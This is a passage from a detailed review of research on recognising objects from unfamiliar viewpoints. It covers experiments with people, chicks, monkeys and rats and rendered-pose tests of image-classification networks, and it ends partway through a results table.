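In both rows, the totals rank the three kinds of view in the same order of difficulty as the human errors do. Without the stretching, a view at right angles would score 0.76 and a view beyond the pair 0.66 in both arrangements, which is the wrong order for horizontal training. Any stretching factor between about 1.15 and 1.59 gives the correct order in both arrangements. Bülthoff and colleagues make a similar adjustment to explain the human results, giving the horizontal and vertical directions different weights. This adjustment makes the theory easier to fit, so the match in the horizontal case is weaker evidence than it first appears. The theory needs no such adjustment to explain why views between the training pair are easier than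 views beyond it.

### Depth and deformation

Flat images on a screen might make people look more dependent on familiar views than they are with real objects. Edelman and Bülthoff therefore tested some views in stereo, showing each eye a slightly different image to convey depth. Participants learned a closely spaced series of views and then saw test views up to 120 degrees from the centre of that series. The average error rate was 14.0% without stereo and 8.1% with it. By the last session, error rates were almost the same in both conditions, except between 50 and 80 degrees, where people did much worse without stereo. Errors depended on how far the object had turned, both with and without stereo.

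Another experiment compared rotating an object with deforming it, which changes its shape. Participants learned one view of each object and then assigned new images to one of two objects. They made few mistakes when the researchers rotated the picture in its own plane or stretched the object in depth, but many more when the object rotated in depth. Bülthoff and colleagues conclude that success depended mainly on how much the flat image had changed. A system that matched images to a rigid three-dimensional model should have made fewer mistakes with the rotated object than with the stretched one, because rotation does not change an object's shape.

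Later results also raise problems for simple interpolation. *Generalization between canonical and non-canonical views in object recognition* (Ghose and Liu, 2013) tested interpolation's prediction that people should do better when they learn a poor view and are tested on a canonical view than the other way round. This was true when participants had to tell similar objects apart, but not when the objects belonged to different everyday categories. The result reversed when participants had to recognise the exact image instead of the object. They also often called a new image of an object they had seen "old", despite instructions not to. Ghose and Liu argue that people do not store views independently of one another.

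### The dispute over distinctive parts

Biederman and Gerhardstein (1993) replied that bent wires are a poor guide to ordinary recognition because they differ from one another only in their lengths and angles. They took line drawings of ten such objects and replaced the middle segment of each with a different geon. Participants saw one of the new objects and then had to pick it out from the others when it was rotated by up to 60 degrees. Response times rose by only about 0.2 milliseconds per degree, or about 12 milliseconds for the full 60 degrees.

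Tarr and Bülthoff (1995) objected that participants knew the target and had only a few alternatives, so they could search for its distinctive part. Eley's letter-like shapes have a similar problem. Biederman and Gerhardstein replied that people use distinctive parts spontaneously and that their experiment showed this.

Biederman and Bar (1999), in *One-shot viewpoint invariance in matching novel objects*, tried to settle the question by preventing participants from knowing what to look for. Participants saw an unfamiliar two-part object for 400 milliseconds, then a mask, then a second object for 300 milliseconds, and decided whether the two objects were the same. Objects that differed did so in a single detail, which was either a non-accidental property, such as a straight cylinder becoming curved, or a metric one, such as a cylinder becoming longer. The researchers chose the changes so that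 both kinds were, on average, equally easy to notice when the objects faced the same way.

The two kinds of change were no longer equally easy to detect when the second object was turned by an average of 57 degrees. *Recognizing Depth-Rotated Objects* (Biederman, 2001) reports that errors rose by only 2% for non-accidental changes but by 44% for metric ones. Participants then detected metric changes less often than they would have by guessing. The metric changes had altered the images at least as much as the non-accidental ones, so overall similarity between images cannot explain the gap.

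This is strong evidence that people do not treat all differences between images alike, but weaker evidence that viewpoint does not matter, because the researchers chose rotations that kept the same parts identifiable. For six of the 12 objects, the non-accidental changes were easier to notice even when both images showed the rotated view.

Biederman and Gerhardstein proposed three conditions under which recognition should not depend on viewpoint. The objects must break down into simple parts, differ in those parts or in how they are arranged, and show the same parts in both views. Hayward and Tarr met all three conditions in *Testing conditions for viewpoint invariance in object recognition* (1997). Their participants still became slower and less accurate as the viewpoint changed, both when matching pairs of objects and when naming them.

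Biederman and Bar (2000) attributed these results to the stimuli. They argued that in many of Hayward and Tarr's images the smaller part was hard to separate from the larger one, and that some views nearly hid the features that identified a part. A curved cylinder, for example, can look almost straight from certain angles. Biederman also points to a flaw in matching tasks. If the second object is identical, unturned and in the same place, nothing on the screen appears to have changed, so people can answer "same" without recognising anything. This makes unturned objects seem easier to recognise than they are and exaggerates how much rotation impairs performance. Shifting the position of the second object greatly reduced this impairment.

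The flaw cannot explain the naming results, though, because naming does not involve comparing two pictures. Biederman accepts that small costs often remain even when objects have distinctive parts, and suggests that people may also remember the particular view they saw. Researchers still disagree about how large these costs are and whether they come from recognition itself or from something added to it. Biederman notes that supporters of stored views also find smaller rotation costs for objects with distinctive parts than for objects without them.

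### Naming a category and telling individuals apart

Much of the disagreement arises because studies use different tasks. Bülthoff and colleagues report that speed and accuracy often do not depend on viewpoint when people only have to name an object's everyday category, such as "chair" or "car". One exception is a view that severely distorts the object's shape, for instance by foreshortening. When people have to tell apart individual objects with similar parts, such as two faces or two models of car, performance normally depends on viewpoint.

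Poor views also slow the naming of everyday objects, though they rarely lead to wrong names. When objects closely resemble each other, poor views increase errors as well.

Bülthoff and colleagues warn that when naming a category does not depend on viewpoint, people may already have stored enough views of it. To check this, researchers would have to teach people new categories from a limited range of views and then test them on other views.

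Biederman disputes that people often need to make fine metric distinctions. Even a square table and a round table differ in a non-accidental property. To tell apart two chairs of the same model, people look for a scratch or a stain instead of comparing their overall shapes. Biederman makes an exception for faces, which people can distinguish easily but find hard to describe part by part.

Even among similar objects, the effect of orientation on recognition depends on how the objects differ. In *When does Human Object Recognition use a Viewer-Centered Reference Frame?* (1990), Tarr and Pinker found that orientation had no effect on naming times when the order of the parts along one dimension was enough to identify an object. When people had to consider two dimensions, such as left-right and up-down, the times suggested that they mentally turned the object to a familiar orientation.

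Tjan and Legge (1998), in *The viewpoint complexity of an object recognition task*, argue that researchers had relied too much on the visual system to explain these conflicting results. The task and the set of objects partly determine how much performance depends on viewpoint. Any observer must tell bent wires apart by details that change with every turn, whereas a cylinder and a wedge are easy to tell apart from most sides. The 40-degree limit that Rock and DiVita found for wires therefore cannot predict how far a chair can be turned before people fail to recognise it.

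## Animals and infants whose visual experience is known

Adults can easily tell a cylinder from a wedge, perhaps because of the shapes themselves and perhaps because they have seen thousands of both. Experiments with invented objects control what participants know about those objects, but not what they have already learned about how objects look as they rotate. A newly hatched chick has no visual experience, so researchers can choose the first object it sees and the angles from which it sees it. Researchers cannot raise human infants this way, but a small camera on an infant's head can record much of what comes into view. Monkeys and rats need parental care, so experimenters usually control only what these animals see of the test objects.

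### Chicks raised with a single object

Chicks can walk on the day they hatch. They also imprint, becoming attached to an object they see soon after hatching and trying to stay close to it. Researchers can therefore test which of two objects a chick treats as the one it imprinted on by measuring how long it spends near each, without any training or reward.

Wood (2013), in *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations*, used this behaviour to test recognition from new views. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, describe the experiment, which provided data from 35 chicks. Each chick hatched in darkness and lived alone in a chamber with a screen at either end. In the first week, the only object it saw was one of two computer-generated objects, shown from either the front or the side. The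 object rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. In the second week, one screen showed this object and the other showed an unfamiliar one. The familiar object appeared over 12 ranges of angles, 11 of them new.

The unfamiliar object was the same size and colour as the chick's own object, and always appeared from the angles at which the chick had first seen its own. On most trials, the unfamiliar object therefore matched the pictures from the first week more closely, pixel by pixel, than the chick's own object did. A chick that chose by this similarity would usually have gone to the wrong screen.

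Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) report in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* that 87% of the chicks recognised their object across the new views. Their statistics imply that they analysed 23 of the birds, which would mean that 20 succeeded.

This is strong evidence that chicks can go beyond the views they have seen, but the task was made easier by asking each chick to tell its object from only one other. A chick could have relied on a single part visible from most sides. The chicks had also seen more than one view of their object, because they had watched 60 degrees of smooth movement for a week from wherever they stood in the chamber.

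Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, showed ten chicks three still images of an object, 15 degrees apart, which changed once a second. The earlier chicks had seen 72 images in smooth sequence. Each chick had 189 test trials, in which the object was turned by up to 60 degrees to either side and up or down. The chicks spent more time with their own object on 59% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. The standard error was 3 points, so they probably did recognise the object, but not reliably.

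The abrupt movement may have made learning harder. Pandey and colleagues cite other experiments in which chicks raised with jerky motion failed to recognise their object from new viewpoints. The type of image matters too. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, 12 chicks grew up with a line drawing of an object that moved through the same 60-degree range. They recognised it from new views less well than 11 chicks whose object had ordinary surfaces. Soto and Wasserman write in *Promoting rotational-invariance in object recognition despite experience with only a single view* that pigeons usually need training on several views before they can recognise an object from new ones.

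Wood concluded that the machinery for recognising objects from new views is an inherent feature of the newborn brain, but the tests took place in the chicks' second week of life. If a visual system takes in ten images a second, as Pandey and colleagues roughly estimate, a chick that sleeps half the time will have received about three million images by then. The chicks could have learned a good deal from these.

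### Networks trained on the chicks' surroundings

To test whether a week with one object could be enough, researchers can give the same experience to a learning system that starts with no knowledge of objects. Pak and colleagues built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and placed simulated animals in it. Each had a camera, a small neural network that processed the images, and a body that could move and turn. The network received a reward for encountering something new, but none for approaching the object. The researchers trained 312 of these simulated animals and then gave them the chicks' test.

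All the chicks imprinted, but only 37% of the agents did. 5% of the agents recognised their object across new views, while 21% preferred the unfamiliar object, which looked more like what they had seen in training. The 5% may be an overestimate, because if the agents had to pass the same statistical threshold as the chicks, $p < 0.05$, up to one in 20 could have passed by chance.

These results do not show that the agents' networks failed to learn the object's shape, because an agent with no tendency to stay near its object will fail the test however well it recognises the object. The same problem affects *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, in which all the chicks and none of the simulated chicks passed a test of recognising an object across new backgrounds and viewpoints.

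Pandey and colleagues removed the problem by testing only the visual part. They recorded 10,000 images from an agent moving through each simulated chamber and trained image-recognition networks on them without labels. They then stopped training the networks, added a simple classifier, and trained it to distinguish the two objects using labelled images from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles. On the remaining range, the classifier was right 68.5% to 82.6% of the time, depending on how the network had learned.

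The chicks had no labels and saw only one object from one range of viewpoints during their first week, while the classifier saw both objects from 11 ranges. Part of the classifier's score must therefore come from its own training and from the built-in structure of the networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The researchers measured this part by testing untrained networks. The table compares the networks' accuracy before and after training. The 4-layer network was trained to treat images close together in time as views of the same thing. The other two learned by matching altered copies of the same image, a method called SimCLR.

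| Network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from time | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, SimCLR | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, SimCLR | 76.1% | 80.3% |

An untrained network with 34 layers did better than some of the trained ones, so a score of 76% is little evidence of learning. The 4-layer result is more informative because that network scored close to chance before training. Training on images of a bare chamber containing one object raised its score by nearly 25 points.

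In a further test, closer to the chicks' situation, the researchers trained a network to reconstruct images of one object from one range of angles, then measured its errors on new images of both objects. Errors were smaller for the familiar object, with a t value of 9.0 over about 4,800 images. If there were equal numbers of images of each object, the difference was about $2 \times 9.0 / \sqrt{4800} = 0.26$ standard deviations. With normally distributed errors, the familiar object would have the smaller error in about 57% of random pairs. The network had therefore learned only a little that carried over to new views.

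Pandey and colleagues also found that networks that learned from time tended to do well and badly on the same ranges of angles as the chicks. This is limited evidence that the networks and chicks share a method. There were only 12 ranges, and some views may be harder for any observer because they show less of the object.

The experiments weaken the argument that chicks must hatch with special knowledge of objects, because a general learning method can learn some of that knowledge from the same surroundings. But they do not show that chicks learn this way.

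### Monkeys trained on one view

Experiments with monkeys show in more detail how recognition declines as an object turns. In *Viewer-Centered Object Recognition in Monkeys*, Logothetis, Pauls and Poggio (1994) tested three young rhesus monkeys on computer-generated objects like the bent wires and amoeba shapes from the human experiments. A monkey first watched an object rock 10 degrees to either side of one view. It then saw up to ten still images and pressed one lever for the same object and another for a different one. The researchers used 60 to 120 other objects for comparison and gave no feedback during these tests.

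The monkeys recognised wires well near the view they had learned. Detailed results for one monkey show that it identified fewer than 40% of views rotated more than about 30 to 40 degrees from the learned one. Results were similar for amoeba shapes, which have solid surfaces. For some wires, recognition recovered at around 180 degrees, where the image was almost a mirror image of the original. This did not happen with the amoebas, whose front and back look different.

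Unlike Rock and colleagues' human participants, who had not known that the wire figures might turn, the monkeys could learn this during training. Before the main tests, they spent about four months learning to recognise objects of one type across turns of up to 90 degrees in both directions, with rewards for correct answers. They could do the task with several types of object after about six months. They still could not work out what an unfamiliar wire would look like from the side.

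Logothetis and colleagues then trained a monkey on two views of a wire object, 120 degrees apart. It recognised new views between them but almost none outside that range, as view interpolation predicts. The halfway view was 60 degrees from each trained view, further than the monkeys could usually generalise from a single view. This monkey had also had more practice, with 600 presentations and feedback on its answers, but practice alone should have improved recognition on both sides of each trained view. After brief training on the halfway view, it recognised every view from 0 to 120 degrees.

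About ten views were enough for the monkeys to recognise an object from anywhere on the view sphere. A simple calculation shows why this number is plausible. The views within an angle $r$ of a learned view cover a fraction $(1 - \cos r)/2$ of the sphere, or 6.7% for 30 degrees and 11.7% for 40 degrees. Ten such patches would therefore cover at most 67% of the sphere at 30 degrees. At 40 degrees, their combined area would be 117% of the sphere, but some of it would be lost to overlap. Interpolation between learned views would help to fill the gaps.

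However, the monkeys recognised common objects, such as a teapot, from every view tested, without first studying one view. Like Bülthoff and colleagues, Logothetis and colleagues suspect that stored views explain this, but the task was also easier, because the comparison objects were other common objects or simple geometric shapes. The monkeys also recognised wires with a conspicuous feature, such as a sharp bend or a closed loop, from all angles. This agrees with Biederman's point about distinctive parts and means that the limit of 30 to 40 degrees applies to objects that differ only in fine details of shape.

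### Rats, people and a network on the same objects

An animal can recognise an object from a new view by a much simpler method than a person uses. Schnell, Leemans and colleagues (2023), in *A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans*, looked for such differences by testing 11 rats, 45 people and AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, on the same images. Each object had a body with three small spheres attached. The correct object had a concave body and a horizontal row of spheres, and the wrong one had a convex body and a diagonal row. The rats earned a sugar pellet by touching the correct one of two pictures on a screen.

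After training, the rats still chose correctly when the objects differed only in the body (79%) or only in the spheres (68%). They also learned small changes in angle, size and lighting. The main tests then introduced larger changes, including rotations of up to 180 degrees. To avoid teaching the rats the new images, the researchers rewarded a random 80% of these trials, whichever picture the rats touched.

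Rats averaged 77.8% on the training images and 62.3% on the nine tests, a drop of 15.5 points, while people averaged 92.9% and 94.3%. Rats did best when the objects only changed position, at about 70%. They did worse when the objects rotated, scoring between 55% and 60% for turns around one axis, between 60% and 66% for turns around another, and 58.6% for turns around all three axes at once. People scored at least 80% on every test.

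The overall scores do not show what visual information either species used. Schnell and colleagues therefore used AlexNet to select images for two of the tests. Its early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and contrast, and its later layers to more complex combinations. The researchers attached a classifier to each layer and trained it on the same images as the rats. They then searched for pairs of objects that classifiers on the late layers could distinguish but those on the early layers could not, and for pairs with the opposite pattern.

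Rats scored 56.5% on the pairs that needed late layers and 64.8% on the pairs that early layers could solve, whereas people did better on the pairs that needed late layers. This suggests the rats relied on simpler properties of the image. But the evidence for this difference comes from a small set of images, with only seven correct and seven wrong objects in each test.

The pattern of errors across all 287 pairs of images supports the same conclusion. The rats' accuracy correlated with differences in brightness (0.39) and with pixel similarity (0.34). For people, neither correlation was stronger than 0.12. The pairs that were hard for rats were mostly not the ones that were hard for people. The correlation between the two species was 0.18, while the highest that could be expected given the noise in the data was about 0.60. All of AlexNet's layers together explained only 10% of the variation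 in the rats' accuracy and 25% in people's.

Poor eyesight could account for some of this. Pigmented rats can resolve about one pair of light and dark stripes per degree of visual angle, compared with 30 to 60 at the centre of human vision, according to Zoccolan's *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats* (2015). Schnell and colleagues tried to reduce this difference in acuity by showing people each pair of stimuli for only three frames, away from the centre of their gaze, followed by a mask. Human acuity under these conditions is not significantly better than a rat's. Even so, according to the *eLife* assessment published with their study, it is unclear how much of the difference in performance comes from acuity. The people also had a lifetime of experience with solid objects, which the rats did not.

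Rats' recognition strategy may depend on how similar the objects are. In *Object similarity affects the perceptual strategy underlying invariant visual object recognition*, Rosselli, Alemi and colleagues (2015) covered pictures with a mask full of small holes and recorded which visible regions led to correct answers. In an earlier study with two very different objects, rats had relied on largely the same features from one view to another. With two similar objects, the useful regions were smaller, more scattered and less consistent between views. People also depend more on viewpoint when objects are alike. However, only three of the six rats learned the task with similar objects well enough for the researchers to include them. The rats also practised on the rotated views, so the experiment did not test whether they could recognise new ones.

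Vinken and Op de Beeck (2021), in *Using deep neural networks to evaluate object vision tasks in rats*, compared a range of earlier rodent experiments with neural networks. The networks' early and middle layers were enough to account for the animals' performance. Fairly simple features could therefore solve some tests that researchers had designed to require advanced recognition, much as Pinto and colleagues' crude model could sort ordinary photographs.

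### What infants see

Head cameras measure how often infants see things in natural settings, whereas chick experiments set these frequencies artificially. In Clerkin and Smith's mealtime data, the ten most common kinds of object were in view at an average of 83% of meals, and the average for all 40 kinds was 45%. The other 30 therefore averaged about $(40 \times 45 - 10 \times 83)/30 = 32\%$, or roughly one meal in three, so most of them were hardly rare in the way that the underside of a chair is.

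These figures cover the kinds of object in view, but not the angles from which the infants saw them. A cup that appears at every meal might always stand upright at the same distance, or the infant might pick it up and turn it over. Pandey and colleagues cite developmental research suggesting that infants get many varied views by moving around and handling things. An infant's experience could therefore include few kinds of object but many views of each, which is roughly what the chicks had with their one object.

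Infants may therefore learn from the few objects they see most how an object's appearance changes as it turns, and then apply this to objects they seldom see. The chick experiments do not test this, because they tested each chick only on the object it had grown up with. Clerkin and Smith propose a related idea, that infants build up a visual memory of common objects over many meals and can then quickly attach a name to one when they hear it. The recordings are consistent with this, but they do not test what the infants learned. A head camera also films things in front of an infant that the infant is not looking at.

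Training networks on such recordings can test whether they contain enough information to learn from. According to Pandey and colleagues, networks trained on video from young children's head cameras learn to recognise objects and to separate them from their backgrounds. Pandey and colleagues also trained networks on video from head cameras worn by adults going about their day, and tested them on the two objects from the chick experiments. These networks did about as well as those trained in the bare chamber. Some learning methods benefited from the richer surroundings, but SimCLR did better without them. A network can therefore learn to tell two objects apart about as well from many views of one thing as from views of many things.

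To find out whether this is also true of infants, researchers would need to record how often each infant sees particular objects from each side, then test the same infant on the views it rarely saw.

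## Rendered objects turned through every pose

Few photographs show a school bus from below or lying on its roof, so it is hard to collect enough of them to test a vision model. A renderer, a program that draws pictures of 3D scenes, can show a bus in any pose while the lighting and background stay the same. Researchers can also decide how often each pose appears in the test, and this choice strongly affects the results.

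*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested the networks of the time on rendered objects. Those networks are long out of date, but later studies still build on the method.

### A loop of model, renderer and classifier

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best. Twenty were vehicles, and the rest were other things found near roads, such as a traffic light, a park bench and an umbrella. The main network they tested was Inception-v3. It had learned 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. The test repeated four steps:

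1. Choose six numbers that define a pose. Three give the object's horizontal position, vertical position and distance. The other three are angles: yaw turns the object about its vertical axis, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tips it sideways.
2. Draw the object in this pose on a plain grey background, so that the surroundings give nothing away.
3. Give the picture to the network, which assigns a probability to each category.
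4. Record whether the most probable category is correct, then choose a new pose.

The researchers first checked that the network could recognise the models in ordinary poses. They drew each object upright from 12 directions at three distances, and the network named 83.23% of these pictures correctly, compared with 77.45% of real photographs. It did better on the drawings partly because the researchers had discarded models that it did not recognise well.

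They then chose all six numbers uniformly at random from the permitted range. Each object appeared in a million pictures under each of three kinds of lighting. Across the 30 objects, the median accuracy was 3.09% and the mean was 7.1%. Accuracy ranged from 0.29% for a jeep to 49.88% for an umbrella.

Poor graphics do not explain these failures. The researchers collected 150 real photographs that the network had misclassified and posed their 3D models to match. Where the photograph showed an unusual view, the network also misclassified 98.3% of the matching renderings.

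### What the 3.09% measures

Average accuracy depends on how often each pose occurs. If $a(v)$ is the accuracy for pose $v$ and $q(v)$ is how often that pose occurs, the average is

$$A_q = \int a(v)\,q(v)\,dv$$

Random search makes $q$ the same for every permitted combination of the six numbers. Everyday experience does not.

The ordinary views and the random poses differ most clearly in distance. The ordinary views placed the object 4, 6 or 8 units from the camera. The random poses covered a range of 28 units, and the settings that Alcorn and colleagues used to match a second renderer imply distances from 2 to 30. On that basis, 79% of random poses put the object further away than any ordinary view did. An object at 16 units, the middle of the range, covers a quarter of the area it covers at 8 units, and at 30 units it covers about 7% of that area. Only the object's centre had to stay inside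 the picture, so the frame could also cut off much of a nearby object.

Upright objects were rare too, because random pitch and roll put the top of an object within 30 degrees of vertical in only about 4.4% of poses. Only about 0.9% of the sample met both this condition and the limit of 8 units. A network that recognised every object in these fairly ordinary poses, and nothing in any other pose, would therefore score about 1%, so 3.09% is not especially low by that standard.

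But distance cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers ran the same search on three footballs, and the network recognised them in 95% or 96% of poses. Turning a football barely changes how it looks, and its pattern may also be easier to recognise at a small size than the details of a vehicle. The network did less well on a volleyball (53%) and a table-tennis ball (52%), though many of its wrong answers were reasonable, such as "golf ball".

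Some errors on vehicles may also have been near misses. All eight objects that scored below 1% were cars, vans or trucks, and ImageNet has separate categories for minibuses, minivans, police vans and moving vans, which anyone might confuse from below or far away. Many other errors were much stranger, and across the 30 objects the network gave 990 of the 1,000 possible labels.

*ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) later tested 100 3D models, but limited the camera's distance and tilt so that people could still recognise the objects. ResNet-50 was right on 80.72% of ordinary views and 46.02% of random ones, a drop of about 35 points, compared with about 80 in the earlier study. The narrower range of views probably explains much of the gap between the studies, although the objects and networks also differed.

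The 3.09% therefore does not measure accuracy in ordinary use. If 1% of the objects a camera records were in poses like the random ones, and the rest in ordinary poses, average accuracy would be $0.99 \times 83.23 + 0.01 \times 3.09 = 82.4\%$. The failures could matter even if such poses are very rare, because a self-driving car has to avoid any overturned bus it encounters.

### Small turns and other networks

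Alcorn and colleagues also changed one number at a time. For each object, they took 100 random poses that the network had classified correctly. They then gave one of the six numbers 100 new random values. The table shows how often the new values caused an error and the smallest change that did so. All figures are medians.

| What changed | Share of new values causing an error | Smallest change causing an error |
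|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% change in the object's area |
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |

The table shows that correct answers came in small, scattered patches of the range of poses. It does not show that the network stops recognising an upright bus after a turn of 8 degrees, because the starting poses came from the random search and many were probably odd ones that the network only just recognised. The last column also gives the nearest error in either direction, and a larger turn might have produced a correct answer again.

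The researchers next gave other networks the pictures that Inception-v3 had most confidently misclassified. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. AlexNet's result is only weak evidence that the networks share a weakness, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of all random poses of these objects and would have failed on nearly any selection of them. It gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in only 10.1% of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7%.

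YOLOv3, which finds and labels objects within a picture, was trained on a different collection of photographs from Inception-v3. On 13 objects, it failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence, but on only 19% of those that Inception-v3 had classified correctly with high confidence. The two networks therefore failed on many of the same poses.

One possible reason is that photographers rarely take such pictures. Alcorn and colleagues took a sample of misclassified poses, searched ImageNet's training photographs of the same kind of object for the closest matches, and found nothing similar. However, they measured similarity using AlexNet's internal responses, and a network that cannot recognise an upside-down bus might also fail to match it with another one.

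### One turn at a time

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Amro Abbas and Stéphane Deny used the same rendering method but kept each object near the centre of the picture, at a distance chosen for that object. They turned each object about one axis at a time. Their dataset, ObjectPose, contains 17 objects, including a tank, a forklift and a rocking chair. They selected these from about 30 because ResNet-50 recognised them at least 90% of the time when they were upright.

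They turned each of the 17 objects about three axes in steps of 2 degrees, which gives 180 angles per axis, and rendered each pose against three backgrounds, for a total of $17 \times 180 \times 3 \times 3 = 27{,}540$ images. They left out turns that produce only ordinary views, such as turning a truck about its vertical axis. The 1,683 images within 10 degrees of upright counted as usual poses, and the other 25,857 as unusual.

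All 38 networks did worse on the unusual poses, by 14.5 to 45.5 points and by 29.5 on average. Accuracy was lowest at 90 degrees, probably because a quarter turn often points the top, underside or end of an object at the camera, whereas a half turn often shows a familiar side upside down. The 29.5-point average includes tilts as small as 12 degrees, so it understates the loss at the hardest angles.

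Abbas and Deny also turned the objects in the picture plane, which hides none of their parts. This harmed most networks only slightly less than rotation in depth, so missing information cannot explain all the errors. Center and colleagues found that people show a bigger difference between the two kinds of rotation when they only have to detect an intact object.

Even the best network made mistakes that a person probably would not, such as labelling a tank as a shield and a cannon as a harp. Other errors were more understandable, such as mistaking a hammerhead shark for a tiger shark when its head was out of sight. But the network named a forklift correctly in all of a set of 100 poses that combined two rotations. Abbas and Deny judged the errors by eye, and a later study measured human performance on images of this kind.

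### Backgrounds and training data

The natural backgrounds suited the objects: a garbage truck, for example, appeared on a road. Replacing these backgrounds with plain grey made most networks less accurate on unusual poses but made the best ones more accurate. Rotating the background behind an upright object also harmed the weaker networks but did not affect the best. The weaker networks therefore seem to have relied partly on the background to identify objects.

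The best networks did better when the whole picture turned than when only the object turned against an upright background. Abbas and Deny suggest that the mismatch between object and background lowered their accuracy.

The amount of training data mattered more than the type of network. Networks trained on ImageNet's million or so photographs did poorly, whatever their design. Those trained on 14 million images did better, and the best had used 300 million or more. EfficientNet-L2, which has 480 million parameters and was trained on 300 million images, had the smallest drop, 14.5 points. But a network also needs enough capacity to benefit from more data. A version with 66 million parameters, trained on the same images with the same method, did only about as well as many networks trained on far fewer images.

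Large training sets and large models alone were not enough either. Networks trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures did not beat EfficientNet-L2, possibly because EfficientNet-L2's training included artificially rotated and slanted copies of its images. CLIP also did worse than its 400 million training images would suggest, though unlike the others it had not been trained further on ImageNet's categories. Adding to CLIP's text prompts that the object might be upside down or rotated helped slightly.

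It is unclear how much of the improvement from larger datasets is generalisation, because a collection of 300 million images probably contains more overturned vehicles and toppled chairs than ImageNet does. Abbas and Deny did not count the poses in the training data.

They tested how far their results apply to real objects, using about 10,000 frames, covering ten categories, from videos that people filmed while walking round an object. The networks averaged 5.2 points lower on these frames than on ImageNetV2, a newer set of mostly ordinary photographs, but four of those trained on very large datasets did almost equally well on both.

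Walking round a bench shows its back and ends but not its underside, so the videos contain few of the strangest poses in ObjectPose. The videos are probably also closer to what people see in daily life. For these categories, the same networks lost 10.4 points between the original ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a new set of ordinary photographs. That is about twice what they lost between ImageNetV2 and the videos.

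### Combining changes

Real objects are often both turned at unusual angles and unusually far away. Abbas and Deny tested this combination by rotating objects about three axes at once and shrinking them, on a grey background. The networks' accuracy was between 24.5 and 78.2 percentage points lower than for usual poses. The best network was right 75% of the time.

They found that a simple rule predicted these results well for most networks. It multiplies the accuracy with rotation alone by the accuracy with scaling alone:

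$$P(\text{correct with both}) = P(\text{correct with rotation}) \times P(\text{correct with scaling})$$

If a network gets 85% of rotated images and 90% of scaled images right, the rule predicts $0.85 \times 0.90 = 76.5\%$ accuracy on images with both changes, because it assumes that each change is a separate chance to fail. By the same rule, five changes that each leave 90% correct would together leave 59%.

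The rule counts some errors twice if a network also fails on unchanged images. Suppose the network in the example gets only 95% right when objects are upright and full size. Some of its errors on the rotated images, and some on the scaled images, would then occur without either change. Dividing by the 95% accuracy corrects for this and gives $0.85 \times 0.90 / 0.95 = 80.5\%$.

The rule also fails for some combinations. For the photographs that Zhao and colleagues collected, it predicts that ResNet-50 will get 49.5% right when pose and surroundings are both unfamiliar, but the network scored 43.5%. The corrected rule is further off, predicting 59.0%. Unfamiliar surroundings may reduce accuracy more when the object is already hard to recognise.

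For the six changes that Alcorn and colleagues tested separately, the error is in the other direction. Multiplying the shares of new values that left the answer correct gives about 0.06%, roughly a fiftieth of the 3.09% they measured. The comparison is rough because it uses medians, but a mismatch is expected because the effects of pitch and roll cannot be independent. Changing both by 180 degrees leaves an object upright. Multiplying the shares works best for changes that do not cancel out or make each other worse.

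### Training on difficult views

Training AlexNet on poses it had misclassified helped it recognise the objects in those pictures, but helped much less with new objects. Alcorn and colleagues added 1,300 misclassified pictures of each of their 30 objects to the network's training data. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven new objects from the same categories, its error rate fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%.

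The network had therefore learned mostly about particular objects. The training made this likely, because each category had only one 3D model. The researchers had also added 30 categories just for the new pictures. The grey background was enough to separate these pictures from ordinary photographs, so the network could have told the 30 objects apart by colour or some other simple feature.

Later work used more objects and searched for difficult views more systematically. Dong and colleagues first represented each object as a neural radiance field, a small network that learns the colour and density of each point in space from about 100 pictures and can then render the object from new viewpoints. Their search method, ViewFool, looks for a group of neighbouring camera positions from which a classifier fails. It renders the object from a sample of positions, measures the classifier's error at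 each, moves the group towards the positions with the largest errors, and repeats.

ResNet-50 misclassified 54% of random views and 89% of the views the search found. The search therefore measures performance close to the worst case, not on a typical rare view. The researchers also filmed eight real objects from around the positions they had found, and ResNet-50 failed on at least 81% of the frames for seven of them. The exception was an orange, which looks much the same from every side.

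Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, built this search into training. Their method alternates between finding views that the classifier gets wrong and training the classifier on them:

$$\min_W \sum_i \max_{p_i} \Big[\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_i}\, L\big(f_W(R_i(v)),\,y_i\big) + \lambda H(p_i)\Big]$$

Here $R_i(v)$ is the picture of object $i$ from viewpoint $v$, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $f_W$ is the classifier with parameters $W$. The loss $L$ is large when the classifier is wrong. The search chooses $p_i$, a distribution of viewpoints, to make the loss large, and training then adjusts $W$ to make it small. The term $H(p_i)$ rewards a wide spread of viewpoints, so that the classifier learns to handle more than one difficult view. The new search also allows several separate groups of difficult views for each object,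 whereas ViewFool found one at a time.

The researchers used 1,000 3D models, ten in each of 100 categories. They trained networks on nine from each category and tested them on the tenth. The table gives accuracy on difficult views of the test objects for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a newer type of network called a transformer.

| Training images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs only | 8.98% | 29.10% |
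| Photographs and common views of 3D models | 19.30% | 46.48% |
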